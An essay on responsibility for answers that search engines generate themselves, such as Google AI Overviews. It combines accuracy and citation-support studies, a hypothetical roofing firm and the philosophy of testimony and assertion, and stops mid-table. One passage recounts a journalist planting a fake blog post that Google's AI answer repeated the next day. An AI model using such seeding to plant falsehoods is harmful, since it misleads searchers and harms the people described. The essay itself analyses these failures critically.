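# Who is responsible for an answer that a search engine writes itself

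## How a search engine came to write answers

For most of the web's history, a search engine responded to a query with a list of links to the pages in its index that matched best. The company running the engine, its operator, chose the order of the links, and the searcher chose which to open and what to believe. Several search engines now put a synthesized answer above the list. A language model writes this answer in reply to the query, usually from web pages the system has just retrieved. Google launched its version, AI Overviews, in the United States at its 2024 developer conference, according to 9to5Google's *Google explains AI Overviews’ viral mistakes and updates, defends accuracy*. By June 2026 the feature had passed 2.5 billion monthly users, according to a Google figure reported in EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

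Most searches still get no such answer. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Google also offers AI Mode, where the written answer fills the page and the searcher can ask follow-up questions. In *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, Goodwin (2026) reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October, based on data from Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic. In *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, Haynes (2026) describes AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search as becoming one product.

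### From pointing to telling

A bare ranked link commits the operator only to a guess that the page is relevant to the query. The snippet, the line or two of text under the link, goes slightly further because the engine picks which words to copy and where to cut them, though it still only copies. Gray and Block recount in *Beyond the Search Bar* that when a man named O'Kroley sued Google for defamation over how it displayed its results, a US appeals court noted that Google had removed spaces and changed the font but had added nothing to the text.

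Autocomplete, which suggests queries as a person types, was a stranger step because the suggested phrase need not appear on any web page. The suggestions draw on what other people have searched for. Someone who types "Harlow Roofing", an invented firm, and sees "Harlow Roofing fraud" has read an accusation of sorts, even if nobody has written a sentence accusing the firm.

Search engines then added the featured snippet, a passage copied from one page and placed above the list of results to answer a question. The website still wrote the words, but the search engine's operator made them prominent. Brave, a smaller search engine, later generated summaries for 17% of its results. Some of them combined text from two websites, according to Search Engine Journal's *Brave Search Engine Summarizing Webpages in SERPs*. The text on the results page therefore no longer had to match the text of any page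 on the web.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes the change as one from filtering to generation. Older engines retrieved and ranked documents and left people to compare them and judge their credibility. A generated answer combines those documents into one fluent text, which people can read without comparing the sources. This account slightly overstates how much older engines left to people, since an operator that ranks a page first already steers them towards it. But a searcher looking at ten links can see that there are ten sources and that they may disagree.

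### How the system makes an answer

Google has published a fair amount about the procedure. Its document for website owners, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, sets out the main stages, which Schwartz (2026) quotes at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. A Google patent, *Generative summaries for search results*, goes into more detail. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, says the patent was approved in September 2023 and reports that it is believed to be the basis for the forerunner of AI Overviews that Google launched that year. A company may not use the designs it patents, so the patent is good evidence of what Google's engineers considered but weaker evidence of what runs today.

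The process starts with the searcher's query, but the model can also generate related queries and run them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide to generative search features gives the example of a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, for which the added queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". For "is Harlow Roofing reliable?" they might include "Harlow Roofing lawsuit", and the answer could then mention a lawsuit the searcher never asked about. The operator controls the queries its system adds, though not what people type.

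Google also controls whether an answer appears. According to its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the answer must add something to the ordinary results, and Google must have high confidence in its quality. The company tries to hold answers back on highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and sometimes on breaking news. Xu and colleagues point out that it does not publish the thresholds.

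Next, the system retrieves pages from the search index. Website owners have some control over this, because a page qualifies only if Google can show it in ordinary results with a snippet and the site takes part in the generative features. The operator owns the index and the ranking but doesn't write the pages, and for some queries there are few good ones, which Google calls a data void. A search about a small roofing firm could easily fall into one. An answer can also draw on pages outside the results listed under it. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear in the first page of results for the same query.

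The model may receive only parts of those pages. For AI Overviews, Google supplies it with snippets from the ranked results. The system described in the patent can select a snippet that shares terms with the query, or one whose embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) is close to the query's. A separate model may first condense the material so that it fits. The operator sets these rules, but it doesn't control whether a website puts its qualifications next to its claims. If a newspaper reports a fraud suit in its opening line and the settlement nine paragraphs later, the snippet may include only the suit.

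The model then writes the answer one word-piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word-piece, given the query, the selected passages and the answer so far. The system picks one based on those probabilities, adds it to the answer and repeats. MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026) reports Google's explanation that generative models predict likely sequences of words and do not retrieve facts. Giving the model retrieved passages, a technique known as grounding, makes words that agree with the passages much more probable but does not rule out others. The patent allows for text "not directly (or even indirectly) derivable" from the retrieved pages, which the model produces from what it learned in training.

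Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and argue that nothing in this process separates true continuations from false ones, but their argument leaves out training. Google says it rewards AI Mode's model for statements that are more likely to be accurate and that the model's inputs support, which makes true statements more probable but does not guarantee them. The operator chooses the model, the training and the instructions. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that AI Mode's header no longer shows which model is in use. The operator does not choose the particular sentence, however. Gray and Block note that the same prompt will often produce different responses because the process includes controlled randomness.

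A link beside a sentence may not show where the sentence came from. In one design in Google's patent, the model tags its sources as it writes. In another, the system takes a finished sentence, finds a candidate page (running a new search on the sentence if necessary) and attaches the link if the embeddings of the two texts are close enough. The patent calls this stage corroboration. Similarity is only a rough test of support, however. Sentences about a fraud suit and a fraud verdict share most of their words, so the system may well link a claim about a verdict to a page about a suit.

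The last step is display, where the operator controls nearly everything, including position, type size, links and warnings. In the patent, the system scores its confidence in the text. The answer can appear alone if the score is above an upper threshold, appears with ordinary results if it is between the two thresholds, and does not appear if it is below the lower one. Google also runs checks before it shows a response. These have to be automatic, since the system writes the text only after someone asks. This is a little inconsistent with the company's advice to others. *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google told websites to "manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publishing it.

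An operator therefore has great control over the procedure but very little over any one sentence. A newspaper editor, by contrast, cannot control how a reporter thinks but can cut any line.

### Harlow Roofing, six ways

Suppose Harlow Roofing is a small, licensed, solvent firm, and a homeowner searches for "is Harlow Roofing reliable?" Three web pages are relevant. The first is a blog post by a former customer, who falsely wrote that Harlow lost its licence last year. The second is an accurate newspaper report about a customer who sued Harlow for fraud; the two sides settled, and no court made any finding. The third is an accurate notice of the bankruptcy of Harlowe Roofing, a different company in another state. Here are six things the homeowner might see.

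- (A) A link with a snippet. The list contains a link to the blog post and, beneath it, a line copied from the post: "Harlow Roofing lost its licence last year."
- (B) A sentence quoted with its source. The answer reads: According to a former customer's blog, "Harlow Roofing lost its licence last year."
- (C) A faithful paraphrase of a false page. The answer reads: "Harlow Roofing has been without a licence since last year, when it lost it." A link leads to the blog post.
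- (D) An overstatement of a true page. The newspaper had "sued for fraud". The answer has "found to have committed fraud", with a link to the newspaper.
- (E) A merger of two firms with similar names. The answer reads: "Harlow Roofing has filed for bankruptcy." The link leads to the notice about Harlowe.
- (F) A claim found in no source. The answer reads: "The owner of Harlow Roofing served a prison sentence for tax evasion." No page anywhere contains this. It is an invented claim, of the kind people often call a hallucination.

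The false claim about the licence comes from the blogger in A, B and C, and only the way the system passes it on changes. The system itself made up the fraud verdict, the bankruptcy and the prison sentence, since no person had said any of those things about Harlow before. In practice the distinction is less clear, because an overstatement can go so far beyond its source that it is effectively an invention.

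Real answers have gone wrong in similar ways. Gray and Block describe an AI Overview that falsely reported that the chess grandmaster Hans Niemann had admitted to using a chess engine against Magnus Carlsen. Niemann had vehemently denied it and sued his accusers. The likely source was an admission about online games he had played when much younger, which makes this a case of D. Another AI Overview recommended eating a small rock every day, advice from an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion* that a company had reposted. The overview kept the wording but didn't convey that it was a joke, so the case falls somewhere between a faithful paraphrase and an overstatement.

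In a May 2024 blog post, *AI Overviews*, Google said that overviews generally do not make things up, and that errors usually come from misread queries, misread nuances of language or a shortage of good information. Xu and colleagues later found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews. That figure includes claims that were unsupported but not invented outright.

### The reader and the person described

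The rock and the chess player also show that a false answer can hurt either the reader who relies on it or the person or firm it describes. Often one error hurts both. The homeowner who reads that Harlow committed fraud hires a worse roofer, and Harlow loses the job. But an error can also hurt only one of them. If the answer had said that Harlow was insured when it wasn't, the homeowner might have lost a deposit, and Harlow would have had nothing to complain about.

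Their positions differ as well. The homeowner asked the question, saw the answer and could have opened the links. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a help page, warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place. Harlow received no warning and made no decision. It may never see the text, because the wording varies from one search to the next and, in the patent's design, with the searcher's location and history. Google's guide advises website owners to check their own pages for factual errors, but none of the six errors started on Harlow's website.

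### Publisher, distributor, intermediary

Lawyers have long classified those who pass on other people's words by how closely they are involved with them. A publisher, such as a newspaper or a book publisher, selects and issues material as its own product and is responsible for it much as the writer is, even if the material is a letter from an outsider. A distributor, such as a bookshop or a newsstand, passes on finished works that it has had no chance to read through, and is generally liable for a libel only if it knew or had reason to know of it. An intermediary, such as a web host or a classic search engine, carries, stores or finds other people's content, and many countries have given such services special protection by statute. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge*, a US case that Gray and Block summarize, a court dismissed the claim against AOL, the internet provider that had carried an allegedly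 defamatory article, while the claim against Matt Drudge, who wrote it, continued.

People do not use the words consistently. Gray and Block at one point use "publisher" to mean a neutral conduit, as opposed to an author, but in libel law a publisher is not neutral. The important distinction is whether someone made the statement, chose to issue it, or merely let it through, whatever label they are given.

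All of these categories assume that a person wrote the words first. A person did write the blogger's claim about the licence, even if the search engine paraphrased it, but no person wrote the claim about the prison sentence. When a search engine composes a false statement about Harlow Roofing and shows it to a homeowner, does writing that statement make anyone responsible for its truth? If so, is it the operator, the maker of the model or someone else, and does that party owe the same thing to the homeowner who believed the statement as to the firm it was about?

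## How often the answers are right and whether their sources support them

A sentence in a synthesized answer can be false even when the pages linked beside it support it, and true even when they don't. An answer that repeats the blogger's false claim that Harlow Roofing lost its licence and links to the blog is fully supported, while one that correctly calls Harlow solvent but links to a page about roof tiles is unsupported. Researchers test truth against a known correct answer and support against the linked pages, and many published figures cover only one of the two.

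### The New York Times test

The most quoted figures come from a test that The New York Times commissioned from Oumi, a start-up that builds models for checking claims. The Times published the results in April 2026, in an article reprinted as The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of a little over 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers. It analysed 4,326 Google searches in October, when the Gemini 2 model handled the most complex questions, and the same number in February, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, and most coverage repeated the resulting 9% error rate.

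The article's other well-known number, 56%, is the share of correct answers in February that linked to pages that did not completely support them. It was 37% in October. Oumi also reports that 39% of all the overviews were correct and fully supported. So out of 100 answers, about 9 were wrong, 39 were right and fully supported, and 52 were right but included something the linked pages didn't support.

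Those 52 may be better than they sound. Oumi marked an answer correct if it got the question right, but checked every claim in the answer for support. An overview that gives the right year for a museum's opening, with a good link, and then adds unsourced ticket prices counts as correct but unsupported. Oumi also checked claims against only the fragments of each page that Google's links pointed to, so a claim could fail even if it was confirmed elsewhere on the page.

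Wrong answers appeared with both poor and good sources. The overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year is 1986. Its three links led to an undated Facebook post, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In response to a question about when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organisation's own list, which includes Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

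Google's spokesperson said the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The wrong answers probably don't change the result much. Google has its own corrected version with about a quarter of the questions, and Oumi notes that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two sets. The second objection is harder to dismiss. Another weakness is that AI models did nearly all the judging. GPT-5 judged whether the answers were correct, and Oumi, which sells this kind of technology, used its own model to judge whether the sources supported them. The hand check that Oumi describes for its model covered 25 overviews.

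### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The 11.0% figure for unsupported claims comes from the largest audit of support, by Xu and colleagues. They used a language model to split each overview into single factual claims and compare each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited. The model gave each claim one of five labels. *Clear* means a page states the claim outright, and *Vague* means a page supports it only loosely or by inference. The other three count as unsupported: *Ambiguous* if the cited pages conflict, *Incorrect* if a page contradicts the claim, and *Omitted* if no page addresses it.

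Suppose an overview reads: "Harlow Roofing has been in business for about twenty years. It lost its licence last year and was found to have committed fraud. It offers free inspections." It links to the blog post and the newspaper report, and the report mentions that the firm opened in 2006.

| Claim | What the linked pages contain | Label | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In business about twenty years | Newspaper: opened in 2006 | Vague | Yes | Yes |
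| Lost its licence last year | Blog: the same claim | Clear | Yes | No |
| Found to have committed fraud | Newspaper: settled, no court finding | Incorrect | No | No |
| Offers free inspections | Nothing | Omitted | No | Yes |

The answer scores 50% for support and 50% for truth, but the supported claims are not the same claims as the true ones. If Google added a link to the state's register, which lists Harlow's licence as current, the claim about the licence would become Ambiguous. The support score would then drop to 25%, even though the wording would be no worse and the reader would have a better chance of spotting the error.

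Xu and colleagues used a model to check 98,020 claims, and it labelled 7.0% Omitted, 2.7% Incorrect and 1.4% Ambiguous. Two human annotators reviewed 100 of the model's labels and upheld 98. The total is probably still too high as a measure of Google's mistakes. The researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim that might have come from them, the total would fall to about 5.3%. Weather answers also scored badly because the forecasts had changed by the time the crawler reached the page.

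Oumi found a far higher rate of unsupported claims, 33%. Its questions were harder and it used fragments of pages where Xu and colleagues used whole pages, which probably explains much of the gap. The two studies look much more alike when counted by answer, since 58% of the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained at least one unsupported claim. The average overview made about 13 claims, so even a low rate per claim leaves many overviews with at least one that is unsupported. If unsupported claims fell at random, at 11% each, only about 22% of overviews would have none. The actual figure was 41.9%, so the unsupported claims cluster in some overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half the claims had support.

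### News, propaganda and planted pages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated 2,709 responses. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the responses, a significant sourcing problem in 31% and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, while the other three each had them in less than 25%.

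Human experts can catch errors that a comparison with the linked page would miss. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini used a satirical radio segment as evidence and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. But the test covered chat assistants, not AI Overviews, and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which added a way to fail on sourcing. The raters also worked for organisations with a stake in the result. The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity.

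The figures are also becoming dated. On the BBC's own questions, the share of responses with significant problems had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in the BBC's first round, published in February 2025. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), which compared eight AI search engines and found them all bad at citing news, is even older and now useful mainly as history.

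In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines, but *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the AI summaries above search results fared worse. Thirty questions are too few for a reliable error rate, though the difference between the products is still useful to know. Research by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) also points to a problem with Google's summaries, stated in its title, *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*.

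A single blog post can be enough to plant a falsehood in a search engine's answer. The Times article describes how Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a post claiming he had won an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google's answer to a search for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists put him first. Google replied that most such examples are unrealistic searches. That is a fair objection to this example, but a search for a small roofing firm is realistic and may turn up just as few pages.

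Google's overviews cite decent sources on average. Xu and colleagues scored the cited domains from 0 to 1 using existing expert and crowd ratings. The mean was 0.73, against 0.61 for everything on the first page of results, though the first ordinary link scored slightly higher than the overview's sources. Better sources also did little to make the answers more faithful to them. A language model may have written some of the cited pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four generative search engines and ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector. The detector flagged about 16% of 19,154 pages, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on these systems. The 16% is not an error rate, because detectors make mistakes and AI-written text can be accurate.

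### Test questions and real queries

SimpleQA questions are easy to grade because each has one short, established answer. Real queries are often vague, local, recent or a matter of opinion. Google could do better on them, because SimpleQA questions are deliberately difficult, or worse, because a query such as "is Harlow Roofing reliable?" has no settled answer.

Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using queries that were trending on Google, but 51% of those were about sport, and small firms and private people seldom trend. The EBU and BBC chose questions that audiences had asked, all about the news. So none of these studies gives an error rate for statements about obscure people and businesses, who may be harmed most by false ones.

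### Which Harlow errors the studies would catch

The table applies each scoring method to the six versions of the Harlow result. A "yes" means the method could catch that type of error if the test included it and the scorer knew the subject.

| Version | Oumi, correctness | Oumi and Xu and colleagues, support | EBU and BBC | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: link with snippet | No | No | No | Yes |
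| B: quotation with its source | Only if it answers the question | No | Yes, as missing context | Yes |
| C: faithful paraphrase of a false page | Only if it answers the question | No | Yes | Yes |
| D: overstatement of a true page | Only if it answers the question | Yes | Yes | No |
| E: merger of two firms | Only if it answers the question | Yes, if the checker notices the names | Yes | No |
| F: claim in no source | Only if it answers the question | Yes | Yes | No |

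The support audits cannot detect C, because the system copied the blogger's error. They catch F but classify it as Omitted, along with a true remark about free inspections that no linked page mentions, so the share of Omitted claims does not measure how often the system invents falsehoods. They catch E only if a checker notices one letter, and the error arose because that letter was overlooked.

### From a rate to a number of errors

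The Times article also estimated that there were tens of millions of errors an hour. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 13.7 billion a day. The number of wrong answers depends heavily on how many of those searches show an overview. TechSpot counts one in ten of all searches as a wrong answer, as if every search produced an overview, and gets 57 million an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumes that half of searches produce an overview and that 9% of the answers are wrong, which gives about 616 million a day, or 26 million an hour.

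Xu and colleagues saw an overview on 13.7% of their queries. At that rate the sum is:

13.7 billion searches × 13.7% = about 1.9 billion overviews a day

1.9 billion overviews × 9% = about 170 million wrong answers a day

That is 7 million an hour, roughly an eighth of TechSpot's figure. The estimate rests on two assumptions, either of which could be well off. The first is that trending queries trigger overviews as often as other queries do, and the second is that Google gets ordinary questions wrong as often as SimpleQA's. If the true error rate were only 1%, there would still be about 19 million wrong answers a day. Many would be trivial, such as a museum's opening date off by a year, and the estimate doesn't show how many people read or believe them.

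Google has the real query logs and knows how often overviews appear, so it could estimate the number of false answers much better than anyone outside the company. It can know roughly how many of tomorrow's answers will be false, though not which ones.

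## What a speaker gives a hearer by vouching for a claim

People can use an error rate to work out how far to rely on a source in general. A person who tells someone something can also vouch for that particular claim. Suppose the homeowner skips the search and asks Ruth, who lives next door, about Harlow Roofing. Ruth says they're licensed, and the homeowner believes her. Philosophers call this testimony, because Ruth told the homeowner something so that the homeowner could believe it on her word. They disagree about what entitles the homeowner to believe it and what Ruth takes on by saying it.

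### When a hearer may believe

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that people trust testimony because they have found that reports usually match the facts, much as they have found that dark clouds usually bring rain. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes his remark that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life". Philosophers call Hume's position reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. In the modern form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, which cannot rest on more testimony, and must have no outstanding reason to doubt the claim.

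The best argument for reductionism is that people would otherwise be free to believe almost anything. Someone who read the blog post about Harlow's licence, and knew nothing for or against the blogger, could accept it without questioning it.

The usual objection is that hardly anyone has the independent reasons. To establish that people generally tell the truth, the homeowner would have to check a vast number of reports, on subjects from medicine to history, in person, since asking Bill whether Alice was right only adds Bill's testimony to Alice's. Elizabeth Fricker, a contemporary reductionist, requires only reasons to trust Ruth on this subject and this occasion, which the homeowner may have if Ruth's earlier recommendations turned out well. But a three-year-old has no such record of a parent's reports, and neither does a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. Fricker makes an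 exception for young children. Tim Kenyon answers that context can give the traveller reasons, since a passer-by probably knows the street and has nothing to gain by lying.

Anti-reductionists hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, compared testimony to perception. People trust their eyes without first proving that eyes are reliable, and Reid thought that nature or God had likewise disposed them to tell the truth and to believe one another. C. A. J. Coady added an argument about language, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* calls his "Davidsonian argument", after the philosopher Donald Davidson. He argued that nobody could learn what a community's words mean unless its members mostly applied them to the right things, so an outsider could not understand their reports as reports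 if nearly all of them were false. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) quotes Tyler Burge's principle that a person may accept anything intelligible that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it. Burge reasons that intelligible speech normally comes from a rational being, and that reason normally aims at truth.

The standard objection is again that this view makes hearers gullible. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of both camps, imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English. It records that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to believe or doubt this, and believing it seems irrational. Coady's argument doesn't help much with this case or with Harlow, because a language can survive many lies about roofers. Some anti-reductionists therefore add that a hearer must stay alert for signs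 of error.

With that addition, the two camps nearly agree about Ruth. A reductionist counts her good record as a reason to believe her, and an anti-reductionist would count a bad one as a reason to doubt her. They still disagree about sources the hearer knows nothing about, such as the blogger.

### Evidence and a person's word

So far, almost all that has mattered about Ruth is her accuracy. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that a speaker also matters because telling someone something gives them a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Boyer (2019), in *La parole donnée*, a review of Moran's later book, illustrates evidence with the film *Blow-Up*, in which a fashion photographer enlarges a picture and discovers that he has accidentally photographed a murder. In court, the enlargement could prove by itself that a man died in the park, whatever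 the photographer intended. If he had watched the killing and described it to the court, the court would have had his word, and he would have been accountable for it.

Moran builds on Paul Grice, who in 1957 analysed telling as an act with an open intention behind it. Ruth means the homeowner to believe that Harlow is licensed, and to believe it partly because the homeowner recognises that Ruth wants this. But people don't normally treat somebody else's wishes as a reason to believe anything. Moran argues that Ruth gives the homeowner a reason by also freely and openly taking responsibility for the truth of the belief. According to the review of his book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the homeowner then has a right to complain if Ruth can't make good on it. Philosophers call this account the assurance view.

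Moran also argues that speech would be poor evidence. A detective who learns that someone left a footprint on purpose, to make the detective believe something, will stop trusting it. Speakers always produce their words on purpose, so if words worked like footprints, hearers ought to distrust all of them. The reviewer is not persuaded, and makes the good point that people sometimes arrange evidence to help. If a host leaves the porch light on so that guests can find the house, the guests have no reason to distrust it. But the distinction between giving evidence and vouching for a claim survives. The reviewer grants that a man who walks to the fridge for a beer gives onlookers evidence that there is beer in it, but does not take responsibility for their believing so, as he would if he told them.

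Edward Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. If Ruth tells the homeowner that it's noon, and the homeowner has no doubts about her watch but still gives her word no weight, Ruth can fairly feel slighted. She has no such grievance against a passer-by who overhears her and disregards what she said. Hinchman's main example is a couple, Stephen and Anna, on their way home from visiting her parents. Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother, but if he tells her so they will have a row. So he muses, as if to himself, that some of those remarks did seem a bit cruel. If it works, Anna learns what he believes and can treat that as evidence. But he hasn't told her anything, so she can't demand that he justify it.

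### Lackey's objection

People also vouch for things that are false. Lackey criticizes the assurance view on the grounds that the assurance does nothing to justify a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case in which an eavesdropper overhears a friend tell someone that an ice cream shop is open. The eavesdropper knows as much about the friend as the person addressed does, and judges what people say just as well. Only the person addressed received an assurance, yet the two beliefs seem equally well founded. If the friend is unreliable about opening hours, the beliefs are equally badly founded, and the assurance does not make the addressed person's belief any better.

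In Lackey's view, a hearer needs a reliable statement from the speaker. In *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book of the same name, Zimmerman (2008) describes Lackey's example of Fred, whose trustworthy friend Helen sincerely but mistakenly recommends Lucy as an expert on birds. Lackey holds that Fred is not justified in believing what Lucy says about the wingspan of the albatross, even though he has excellent reasons to trust her. Zimmerman objects that nobody would blame Fred. That is true, but a blameless person can still be badly placed to know something, as is the homeowner who trusts a confident, well-recommended fool's advice about roofers.

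Lackey also denies that a speaker has to believe what she says for a hearer to learn from it. A creationist teacher, Stella, thinks that God created humans as Genesis describes, but she teaches evolution accurately from the textbook. Her pupils learn that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she doesn't believe and so doesn't know. Lackey concludes that people learn from speakers' statements rather than from their states of mind. Her theory borrows from both older camps. The hearer needs some positive reasons to accept the statement, though weaker ones than reductionists require, and the statement must in fact be reliable.

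As Schmitt explains in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Moran replies that a speaker's assurance is enough to make her words a reason for belief, but whether the reason is a good one depends on background conditions, including her sincerity and whether she took proper care over the belief. On this account, a careless Ruth gives the homeowner a reason, but a bad one. Schmitt notes that this weakens Moran's comparison between telling and promising. A careless promise still binds the person who made it, and the other party has good reason to hold her to it, but a careless assurance gives nobody a good reason to believe the claim.

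Moran agrees that the eavesdropper gets the same reason to believe as the person addressed, but says that only the person addressed gets the right to complain. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares this to a speed limit, which only the police can enforce but which lets every driver count on others to slow down. *Assurance views of testimony*, by Nickel, applies the same idea to speech, saying that speakers who know they may have to defend a claim will take more care before making it. Accountability can therefore make people more reliable, provided they expect someone to call them to account and mind when it happens. Nickel's own example of accountability failing is Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist whose colleagues took his word. He had a senior post and a reputation to protect, but still based much of his published work on fraudulent data.

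Faulkner (2021) points out a problem for the assurance view in *The presumption of assurance*. A liar presents himself as accountable just as an honest speaker does. If the hearer needs evidence that an assurance is genuine, the view turns into reductionism, and if the hearer may presume so by default, it turns into anti-reductionism. Faulkner responds by appealing to trust. The homeowner expects Ruth to tell the truth partly because the homeowner is relying on her, and so sets aside the possibility that she is lying. This explains why the homeowner would feel let down on learning that Ruth had only guessed, even if she guessed right, but it is harder to see how trust makes the homeowner's belief more likely to be true.

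Stella is less of a problem for the assurance view than she looks. Moran distinguishes believing a claim from having the justification one presents oneself as having for it, and Stella has the justification without the belief. She can still answer her pupils' questions, and they can still complain if she gets the textbook wrong. Zimmerman adds that people like her are rare. Most people who say things they don't believe are liars or flatterers, so a sensible listener cares what the speaker thinks.

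Lackey seems to be right that no assurance can make an unreliable speaker a source of knowledge. But an assurance does change what the hearer can do if the claim turns out to be false. The homeowner can ask Ruth, who lives next door, to explain why she made a false claim, but can only replace a faulty thermometer.

### What an assertion commits the speaker to

To assert something is to put it forward as true and become answerable for it. Robert Brandom describes this as a change in what people may demand of one another. Once Ruth has asserted that Harlow is licensed, others may repeat it on her authority, and she has a duty to defend it by showing what entitled her to say it. Hinchman thinks she owes this defense only to the person she told, and that in everyday life a simple one is enough. Ruth could say, "I looked them up on the state register."

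Timothy Williamson proposed a stricter rule, which is that one must assert only what one knows, as Ball puts it in *Response to Hindriks and Kooii*. Under this rule, Ruth does something wrong if she guesses that Harlow is licensed, even if she is right. Philosophers dispute the rule on several grounds. Frank Hindriks suggests that it applies only where the situation calls for sincerity, and Lackey uses Stella as an example of someone who properly asserts what she does not know.

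Lackey also describes a case, quoted in *Knowledge and Assertion*, a critique of her work, in which a speaker knows something but arguably shouldn't assert it. Matilda, a cancer doctor, comes back from a day off, and a competent medical student tells her that a patient has pancreatic cancer. They have no time to go through the scans or the reasoning, so Matilda gives the patient the diagnosis purely on the student's word. She may well know that it is correct, because the student is reliable. But the patient will want to know what the scans showed, and she can't tell him. The case suggests that someone can know something without being ready to give reasons for it, and that an expert's patients or clients can expect both knowledge and reasons.

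A hearer can also pass a challenge back to the speaker. If the homeowner's brother asks how the homeowner knows that Harlow is licensed, "Ruth told me" is a fair answer, and he can take his doubts to Ruth. If she heard it from the firm's owner, she can refer him to the owner. Philosophers call this passing the buck. Benjamin McMyler treats it as a sign that testimony differs from evidence, since people who draw their own conclusions from evidence have to defend them themselves. According to Baker and Clark, Sanford Goldberg uses the same idea to argue that even reductionists can accept that testimony gives a unique kind of knowledge.

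Philosophers disagree about who may refer challenges to a claim back to the speaker. *The epistemic significance of address* (McMyler 2013) restricts this right to the people the speaker addressed, while Krista Lawlor extends it to eavesdroppers. Nickel mentions some evidence that ordinary people side with McMyler, but he suspects that this has more to do with privacy, since it's rude to cross-examine someone who wasn't talking to you. Neither view covers a firm that the claim is about. If Ruth falsely says that Harlow has lost its licence, Harlow has not relied on her and has no belief to defend. It has a grievance, as libel law recognises, but theories about what speakers owe their hearers don't explain it.

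A speaker can withdraw from these commitments, though not completely. *Retraction and Testimonial Justification* describes someone who tells a friend that a shop will give free hats to its first ten customers the next day. The friend camps outside, and late that night the speaker phones to say that the date may be wrong. The friend can no longer rely on the speaker's word, but can still be angry about having camped out. The paper also uses retraction to argue against the assurance view. A speaker can say "I take it back" without suggesting that the claim is false or giving any reason to doubt it. This ends her commitment, but the paper argues that the hearer's belief may still be justified. If so, the commitment can't be what justifies it.

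### Asserting, quoting, reporting and pointing

Ruth can pass on the story about Harlow's licence without asserting it. What she has to answer for depends on how she does it.

| What Ruth does | What she says | What she answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts | "Harlow lost its licence last year." | Harlow lost its licence |
| Quotes | "A former customer wrote, 'Harlow lost its licence last year.'" | The customer wrote those words |
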